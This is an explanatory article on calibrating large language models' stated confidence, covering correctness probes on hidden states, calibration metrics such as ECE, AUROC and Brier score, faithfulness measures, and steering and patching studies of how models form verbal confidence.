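# Training language models to state confidence that matches their internal signals of correctness

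## What are stated confidence and the internal signal of correctness, and how are they compared?

When a large language model answers a factual question, its stated confidence is how sure it says it is, written as a number ("90%") or a phrase ("very likely"). Models tend to state high confidence whether or not the answer is right. The numbers that the network computes while producing the answer are often more informative, and a small classifier can use them to predict fairly well whether the answer is correct. Since 2022, researchers have fine-tuned models to state confidence that matches how often their answers are correct, and some recent work uses those internal numbers as the training signal.

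In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, which UK city was the first European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow, but the model answered York and stated its confidence as 85 out of 100. A classifier that read the model's internal numbers scored the York answer 0.665, which is still too high for a wrong answer but noticeably lower than the model's stated confidence.

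### Hidden states and probes

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers (40 in Qwen3-14B). Every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, while the earlier ones hold intermediate results that never appear in the output.

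A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A sum of 1.39 becomes a probability of 0.8, and a sum of −0.41 becomes 0.4. To find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, a researcher has the model answer thousands of questions with known answers, saves the hidden state at a fixed position, and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which picks the values of $w$ and $b$ that make the recorded marks most probable. This doesn't change the language model's own weights. Xi and colleagues used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and read the hidden state at the last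 token before the answer, after the model had finished its written reasoning.

If the probe also predicts well on new questions, the hidden states contain an internal correctness signal, meaning information that can be used to predict whether the answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reported such a signal at the tokens of the answer itself, and it was stronger than earlier work had found. The probe's success does not show whether the model itself uses this information.

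### Stated confidence, measured accuracy and answer agreement

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used stated confidence as a training target and called it "verbalized probability". They distinguished it from the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even when the model puts nearly all its probability on the claim. Stated confidence is about the claim, and any system that outputs text can supply it.

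The confidence a model states depends on the prompt, so any figure for stated confidence applies to a particular model and prompt together. Xi and colleagues' prompt has the model reason step by step and then end with its answer and a whole number from 1 to 100. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that asked for confidence in the same response as the answer or in a second turn, for one guess or several with a probability for each, and for numbers or phrases from a fixed list. It converted the phrases into probabilities using a survey of 123 people. On science exam questions, GPT-3.5's calibration error (defined below) was 0.234 when the model gave one guess and 0.065 when it gave four.

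Two more quantities come from asking a model the same question repeatedly. The answers vary because models normally pick tokens partly at random. Measured accuracy, which papers usually call "empirical accuracy", is the share of samples on one question that are correct. Answer agreement, usually called "self-consistency", is the share that give the same answer, right or wrong. If ten samples on the City of Culture question gave York eight times and Glasgow, the correct answer, twice, measured accuracy would be 0.2 and agreement on York would be 0.8. Agreement is appealing mainly because, unlike measured accuracy, it doesn't require an answer key.

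Lin and colleagues used a coarser measure of accuracy in their training data. They computed the share of 100 arithmetic questions of one type that GPT-3 got right, and used that share as the label for every question of the type. As they acknowledge, "10 × 10 = 100" could then get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Once each answer has a confidence label, the simplest way to teach it is supervised fine-tuning: take a trained model and go on training it on example texts that show the desired behaviour. For a question $q$ and a target response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

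$$L = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q),$$

which is to say that it makes each token of the target more probable, given the tokens before it. If the target ends in "York, 66", the model becomes more likely to write 66 in that place. The loss has no notion that 66 is a quantity. Where 66 is a single token, probability that the model puts on 65 earns no more credit than probability that it puts on 5. Lin and colleagues saw a trace of this: their fine-tuned GPT-3 seemed to produce only those percentages that had occurred among its training labels.

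Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments use a cheaper method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). A layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$y = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. If $A$ is 8 × 5,000 and $B$ is 5,000 × 8, training adjusts only their 80,000 numbers. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that $B$ usually starts at zero, so that training begins from exactly the original model, and that the product $BA$ can be added to $W_0$ after training, so that the finished model runs no slower than the original.

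### Three measures, on ten answers

Given $n$ answers, let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, from any source, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its size:

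$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of zero is perfect. Xi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, Lin and colleagues put the same number of answers in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe a version with squared distances. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence, with half a point for a tie. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers,

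$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on both calibration and discrimination. A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence, because if an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model states confidence $p$, the expected score $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$ is lowest at $p = q$.

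Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and states 95% confidence in every answer. All ten answers fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.35. Every right answer ties with every wrong one on confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²)/10 = 0.3625.

A probe reads the hidden states behind the same ten answers. It gives 0.8 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which are right. Each group's accuracy matches its score, so the ECE is 0. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The Brier score is 0.20.

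| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated: 95% for all | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3625 |
| Stated, rescaled: 60% for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Probe: 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The middle row replaces each 95% with 60%, which requires knowing only that the model gets 60% of answers right. This brings the ECE down to zero but doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant prediction at the base rate is perfectly calibrated. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a method works. The Brier score also reflects whether confidence distinguishes more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Rescaling lowers it from 0.3625 to 0.24 by removing the 0.35² = 0.1225 due to miscalibration. The probe lowers it by a further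 0.04, to 0.20, by telling the two groups of answers apart.

Practical rescaling methods are more flexible than applying one constant, but they have the same limit. Platt scaling passes the raw score through a fitted S-shaped curve. Guo and colleagues describe it along with temperature scaling, a one-parameter variant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. A strictly increasing curve preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot change the AUROC. A step function can merge neighbouring scores into ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, but it cannot separate answers that had the same score. Improving the ranking therefore requires a score from a different source. When Xi and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 and the AUROC stayed at 0.825.

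### Calibration and faithfulness

All three measures compare confidence with the facts. One can also compare it with the model's own uncertainty, and this second kind of agreement is faithfulness. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave it a definition. They split a response $R$ to a question $Q$ into its assertions $\mathcal{A}(R)$. Each assertion $A$ has a decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give it judging by the wording alone, and an internal confidence. Faithfulness is the average closeness of the two:

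$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R;Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}(R)}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

They measured internal confidence by drawing 20 further answers to the question and taking the share that did not contradict the assertion. This is a lenient form of answer agreement, because answers such as "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" differ but do not contradict each other. Another language model judged both the decisiveness and the contradictions. The formula does not use the correct answer.

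The City of Culture question shows how much faithfulness and calibration can differ. With York in eight of the ten imagined samples, internal confidence is 0.8, so the stated 85 has a faithfulness of 1 − |0.85 − 0.8| = 0.95. But York is wrong, and the squared error of the same 85 is 0.72. Yona and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that has learned conspiracy theories from its training text and repeats one with full internal confidence. A calibrated report would have to hedge the claim heavily, which would misrepresent the model's internal state. They also object that calibration requires an ability a model may lack. If it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the only calibrated policy is to hedge everything equally, whereas its own uncertainty is in principle always available to it. Both points are fair, but a faithful report of the model's confidence doesn't help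 a user decide whether to believe the conspiracy theory. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two as separate standards, which diverge when internal uncertainty doesn't match accuracy.

Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence and average the faithfulness over the bins, a score they call cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). A model can score above 0.5 even if its wording ignores its internal confidence. One that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, but by the formula, one that sounded exactly 50% sure of everything would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. Yona and colleagues nonetheless treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores internal confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) also describes 0.5 as the score of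 decisiveness "completely uncorrelated with confidence". A cMFG of 0.7 may reflect real tracking or just a habit of moderate hedging, so one has to check the correlation between decisiveness and confidence as well. Yona and colleagues found that this correlation was weak, though their best combination of model and prompt scored 0.70.

A probe's score partly fits both sides of this distinction. It could count as internal confidence because it is computed from the model's hidden states, but it is also an estimate of whether the answer is correct, because the researcher fitted the probe to right and wrong answers.

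### The internal–verbal gap

The internal–verbal gap is the difference in quality between the probe's confidence and the stated confidence on the same answers. In the ten-answer example, the gap is 0.35 in ECE, about 0.21 in AUROC and 0.16 in Brier score. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated score. In practice, the two scores may not cover the same answers, because a model does not always produce a readable number. On NQ-open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, Qwen3-14B produced one for only 72% of its answers, while the probe could score all of them.

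A probe can read the internal signal directly, but it needs the model's hidden states, and someone who uses the model through a text interface receives only text. Training the model to close the gap between its stated confidence and the internal signal gives that person access to the signal.

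## What does a correctness probe read, and is it good enough to teach from?

A probe's score is worth using as a training label only if it predicts correctness better than the confidence the model already states. Xi and colleagues checked this before fine-tuning, on Qwen3-14B and on Ministral-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers used four sets of 1,000 factual questions and sampled ten responses to each question. One set came from TriviaQA, which also supplied the probe's training questions. The other three were out-of-domain: EntityQuestions (simple questions about named people, places and works), NQ-open, and SimpleQA-Verified, on which under 7% of Qwen3-14B's answers are correct.

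| Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 |

Ministral's stated confidence was even further off, with ECEs of 0.247, 0.627, 0.513 and 0.761 in table order. Its probe had ECEs of 0.023, 0.043 and 0.106 on the first three sets. Missing scores don't explain the gap, because on the 690 NQ-open questions for which Qwen and the models fine-tuned from it usually gave a readable number, the stated ECE was 0.423 and the probe's was 0.067.

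Stated confidence and probe score differ mainly on questions that the model tends to get wrong. Xi and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions into tenths by Qwen's average stated confidence. In the top tenth, stated confidence, probe score and accuracy were all about 0.99. In the bottom tenth, stated confidence averaged 0.675, while the probe score averaged 0.191 and accuracy was 14%.

The EntityQuestions result is the most impressive in the table. About 73% of the answers in the probe's training data were right, so a probe that had learned only that rate would have had an ECE of about 0.47 on EntityQuestions, where 27% are right. The actual probe's scores fell with the accuracy, without any refitting.

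The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stated score, because the researchers fitted the probe to right and wrong answers but didn't adjust the stated score. On TriviaQA, isotonic regression alone makes the stated score as well calibrated as the probe. But the fitted curve doesn't carry over to the three other sets, where it leaves an average ECE of 0.274, against about 0.06 for the probe.

Splitting the Brier score into parts shows where the probe is weak. With $\bar y$ for the overall accuracy and the bins $B_m$ from the definition of ECE,

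$$\mathrm{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\bar y\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. On TriviaQA, the probe's resolution is 0.116, about twice the 0.059 of Qwen's stated confidence. On SimpleQA-Verified, the probe's resolution is only 0.004. Its Brier score there is 0.076, far better than the 0.532 of the stated confidence, but assigning 6.6% to every answer would have scored 0.062. The probe correctly gives low scores to this set overall, but it barely separates the few right answers from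 the wrong ones.

### Which layers, and which tasks

Xi and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of two models, Qwen (40 layers) and Ministral (34 layers). Even probes on early layers predicted correctness better than chance. The signal was steadiest about 60–65% of the way through the network, at layers 21–27 in Qwen and 20–24 in Ministral. Probes nearer the output did worse on the out-of-domain sets.

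The Qwen probe reads layer 24, which was chosen using only TriviaQA validation questions. On those questions, the best probe was indistinguishable from about 40 others that differed in layer, regularisation or the exact internal numbers they read. The worst of the 40 had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, so the 0.014 in the table is probably partly luck. For Ministral on SimpleQA-Verified, the worst had an ECE of 0.217. Both figures are still far below the ECEs of the models' stated confidence, which were 0.529 and 0.761.

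*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests a probe on a very different task, forecasting. The model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events from articles in the prompt. The probe combines hidden states from many tokens instead of reading a single position. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe's ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probability. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

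But the AUROCs were almost identical, 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability. The forecaster's stated probabilities already ranked its answers as well as the probe did, and the probe's only advantage was better calibration. Rescaling the stated probabilities might have achieved much the same on this test set. Calibration also depends partly on how the probe is designed and fitted, not only on what the hidden states contain. Probes that learned to weight some tokens more than others ranked forecasts well but were overconfident, while probes built on how the hidden-state values vary together across tokens were much better calibrated.

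Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two general-purpose models, where the differences in calibration were larger. The probe's ECE was 0.054 against 0.287 on GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 against 0.255 on GLM-4.5-Air. The probes also ranked responses better on both models. After the researchers removed responses whose reasoning gave away the answer or the probability early, the probe's AUROC advantage was a clear 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air. On GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the confidence interval included zero.

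### Ranking several answers to one question

The probe mostly can't pick out the right answer from a handful of candidates, even though its overall AUROC is 0.948. This gap comes from how AUROC pools comparisons.

Suppose a model gets 90% of its samples right on half of all questions and 10% right on the other half. A probe gives 0.9 to every answer in the easy half and 0.1 to every answer in the hard half, so its ECE is zero. In 81% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one comes from the easy half and the wrong one from the hard half, so the right one scores higher. Another 18% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90. But the probe gives the same score to every answer to a given question, so it cannot choose among them.

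To measure that ability, Xi and colleagues used only questions where a model's ten samples included both right and wrong answers, and compared the right and wrong samples within each question. They did the same for answer agreement and stated confidence.

| | Probe, all answers | Probe, within a question | Answer agreement, within a question | Stated confidence, within a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
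| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA-Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Qwen, four sets pooled | – | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |
| Ministral, four sets pooled | – | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

The pooled figures of 0.650 and 0.637 are above chance, but the probe scores a wrong sample higher than a right sample of the same question in about a third of comparisons. Counting how often the model repeats an answer works about as well and doesn't require access to hidden states.

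A selection test gave the same result. Xi and colleagues drew 32 samples per question and kept the answer with the highest probe score. On TriviaQA, the answers kept for Qwen were right 77.8% of the time, against 77.1% for a majority vote. On NQ-open, the probe did worse than the vote, 45.8% against 49.2%. Both methods fell well short of the best possible selection, since at least one of the 32 samples was right for 87.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 69.5% of the NQ-open questions. Ministral's results were equally close, with the vote slightly ahead on three of the four sets.

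### Do hidden states hold more than the output?

Researchers disagree about how much factual knowledge a model's hidden states contain that its output does not show. According to Xi and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inside-Out* that the hidden states contain more knowledge than the output shows.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. They object mainly to the test data in an influential 2023 experiment, in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using hidden states. Most of the false sentences came from templates filled in with a random wrong value, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". A language model would rarely write such a sentence, so detecting it is poor evidence that a probe can catch the plausible mistakes a model does make.

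Servedio and colleagues reproduced the original results, in which the classifier was already less accurate on text the model had written. With hidden states from layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, it was right on 71% of the template sentences about topics it had not trained on. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, the same layer gave 60%, and the best layers gave 64%. The middle layers did better on templates, while the last layers did better on the model's own text. Servedio and colleagues then built harder tests from false statements that are plausible to the model and from its answers to real questions. They conclude that the earlier findings hold up in part, but that generalisation to text the model generates "remains challenging".

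Xi and colleagues trained and tested their probe on a model's own answers, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. Their results fit parts of both positions. Hidden states clearly contain information about correctness that the model's stated confidence leaves out. But repeated samples are also part of the model's output, and they are about as informative as the probe for choosing among answers to one question. A better probe might find more, though the small neural network that Xi and colleagues tried in place of the linear probe was not consistently better.

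Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, also found that sampling is competitive with a probe. They compared stated confidence, a probe and answer agreement on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models, after adjusting each signal's scale. Agreement had the highest resolution, 0.064, followed by the probe with 0.052 and stated confidence with 0.032. However, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, because it stayed close to the average accuracy whatever the question. The probe was at a disadvantage because the researchers had trained it to predict whether samples would disagree, not whether an answer was right.

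### Truth, or an easy question?

If the probe mainly separates questions the model tends to get right from questions it tends to get wrong, it may not need to detect truth. Questions about famous people are easier than questions about obscure ones, and the wording of a question often shows which kind it is.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a baseline that doesn't use the network. It represents each question by its words, giving rare words more weight (TF-IDF), and fits a classifier to that representation. They compared it with probes that read the network's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated anything. In 9 of 11 combinations of a model and a set of factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked at all did not beat the baseline. A probe's success in the first few layers is therefore not evidence that the network has already computed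 whether it can recall the fact.

Deeper layers added some information: at its best depth, the probe beat the word counts in all 11 combinations, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81. But choosing the best of 21 depths slightly inflates the probe's score, and word counts alone achieve most of its gain over chance. These probes predicted disagreement among samples, so the figures don't transfer directly to correctness probes, but they suggest that a prompt-only baseline should be routine.

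Xi and colleagues checked the probe differently, by fitting a classifier to visible features of the response: its length, the number of hesitations, the stated score and the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA the classifier's AUROC was 0.858, against the probe's 0.948, and on the out-of-domain sets its average ECE was 0.332. So the probe detects more than a long or hesitant chain of thought. The check leaves out the wording of the question, where Ghosh and colleagues found much of the signal. A word-count classifier trained on TriviaQA might struggle to stay calibrated on EntityQuestions, as the probe did, but this would need to be tested.

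The forecasting results also suggest that probes pick up on the question, or at least the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as that of the probe that read the reasoning. The model was right 86–94% of the time when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26–33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore predict correctness fairly well by detecting whether the articles seem to contain an answer, which is useful but doesn't assess the forecast itself.

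Difficulty can't fully explain the performance of Xi and colleagues' probe, however. All samples for a question share the same difficulty, so a probe that read only difficulty would have a within-question AUROC of 0.5. The probe for Qwen reached 0.743 on TriviaQA, so it must read something that differs between responses to the same question. That may partly be how typical an answer is for the model, since answer agreement does nearly as well.

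*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gives a more general reason to interpret a successful probe cautiously. Goel and colleagues gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98, but among the corrupted problems it was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. A network can therefore carry a very clear signal that something is wrong with a problem, even if that signal barely predicts whether the final answer will be wrong. Correctness may still be readable in arithmetic, because they trained the probe on corruption, not correctness.

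### What such a probe can teach

Confidence labels mostly need to separate easy questions from hard ones. Someone who asks a model a question usually gets one answer and wants to know whether to check it. A model that learns to state 0.9 for questions it gets right nine times out of ten, and 0.1 for questions it gets right once in ten, will be useful even if neither it nor the probe can identify which answers are the exceptions. Xi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and use the probe as a source of confidence, not to select answers. In one version of their training data, every answer to a question gets the question's average probe score.

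A student trained on probe scores might learn to state 66 instead of 85 for the City of Culture question, but there is little reason to think it would reliably give York a lower number than Glasgow. The probe also doesn't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

The labels are also not very precise. Xi and colleagues split the samples of each training question in half and used one half to estimate the accuracy in the other. With ten samples, the typical error was 0.077 for Qwen's measured accuracy and 0.187 for the average probe score. With one sample, the errors were about equal, at 0.239 and 0.229. Averaging more probe scores helps little, so the probe's error is mostly systematic. The probe gives too few extreme scores. Its average was at least 0.95 for 42% of the questions, whereas measured accuracy was that high for 58%. One advantage of the probe is that it needs an answer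 key only for fitting, not for scoring answers afterwards.

A probe should also be trained on the same kind of task as the questions it labels. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which Qwen is right 94% of the time. The probe still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. A model trained on its scores would have learned to state too little confidence in answers that were nearly always right. The poor calibration came from the transfer from trivia, since a probe trained on mathematics can be well calibrated there. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on harder ones from competitions, where its ECE was 0.083 and its AUROC 0.894.

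## Why does stated confidence not already follow the internal signal?

Stated confidence doesn't follow the internal signal partly because of how reasoning models are trained. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only a correct final answer. As Xi and colleagues point out, a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, and calibration gets no direct reward. This explains why training doesn't push the stated number towards the internal signal, but not what the number reflects. The model might base it on something other than the evidence for its answer, or it might form a good estimate but lose most of that information when it writes the number down.

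A probe can't decide between these possibilities, so researchers alter the hidden states while the model runs and watch whether the stated confidence changes. The simplest such intervention is activation steering, which adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The vector is usually the average hidden state in high-confidence cases minus the average in low-confidence cases. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it.

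### Where the stated number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, forms its confidence. The prompt contains a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and an instruction to choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with a colon, after which the model writes the class. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the instruction that follows. Steering at the line break should therefore change the rating if the model automatically evaluates every answer and stores the result, but should have little effect if it works out its confidence only on request.

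Steering changed Gemma's stated confidence. The researchers built the steering vector from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but only at layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token just before the answer, whose hidden state determines the answer's first token.

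Kumaran and colleagues tested how much the confidence rating depends on the line break by patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They first replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average over other answers. This removed the information about what the model had answered, and its rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at the line break alone, in a single layer. At layer 25 this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the hidden state one token later recovered nothing (−1.4%). In another test, they copied the line break's hidden state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. This lowered the rating even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised it. The hidden state at the line break therefore carries information specific to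 confidence, beyond the content of the answer.

To trace the route, the researchers cut attention links, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Link cut | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, same as the control | – |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
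| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that the model evaluates the answer at the line break and retrieves the result at the colon. But the effects are moderate, and each cut left most ratings unchanged. In the longer prompt, cutting the link from the colon to the line break changed nothing, probably because the information could still travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call this the dominant route but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and mostly in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, replacing the line break's hidden state with an average did not disrupt the rating, apparently because the chain of thought already contained the same information.

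The stored value also reflects more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. An automatic evaluation can still be mediocre, though, and Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that choosing an answer inflates a model's confidence in it, so the stored value may already be too high before the model retrieves it.

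### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, attribute the mismatch to the step from internal estimate to output. They studied versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its confidence that it could solve it. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. They then fitted one linear probe to measured accuracy over 50 samples and another to stated confidence.

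In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning, one probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on test questions, and the other explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. But their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has an accurate estimate of its own ability but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

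Perpendicular weights don't by themselves show that two signals are unrelated. Suppose the probes have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state, which records how its entries vary together. The correlation between the probes' outputs is

$$\mathrm{corr}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

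The cosine is the same expression without $\Sigma$. The two agree if all entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is not true of hidden states in general. For example, a hidden state might have two entries, each with variance 1, that correlate at 0.9. One probe, with weights (1, 0), reads the first entry, and another, with weights (0, 1), reads the second. The cosine between their weights is zero, but their outputs correlate at 0.9.

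Small cosines are also normal between vectors with many entries. Two random directions with 3,600 entries have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3600}$, or 0.017. A useful comparison would be the cosine between two probes fitted to the same target on different halves of the data, since many weight vectors can predict a target about equally well.

Miao and Ungar recognise the problem and add tests that compare whole sets of directions. For each signal they extracted ten directions that predict it, this time from the same hidden states. The average angle between the two sets was 76.0–79.6°, against 79.1° for random sets. These angles have the same weakness as the cosine, but two of the other tests do take the data into account:

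- Canonical correlation analysis looks for the combination of directions in one set that correlates most strongly with a combination in the other. Using five directions per signal, the highest correlation was 0.40, at layer 6, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36.
- After the researchers removed the ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explained variance. After they removed the ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%.

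So the two signals in these results are better described as weakly related than as orthogonal, and a weak relation is enough to explain a large gap between the internal signal and stated confidence.

### Asking for an answer and a confidence together

Miao and Ungar also report that the relation turns negative when one prompt asks for both a confidence and a solution. They compared two vectors: the average hidden state in high-confidence cases minus that in low-confidence cases, and the same difference for high and low accuracy. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between them peaked at +0.26 (layer 21). With the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and fell as low as −0.63 (layer 15). They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well.

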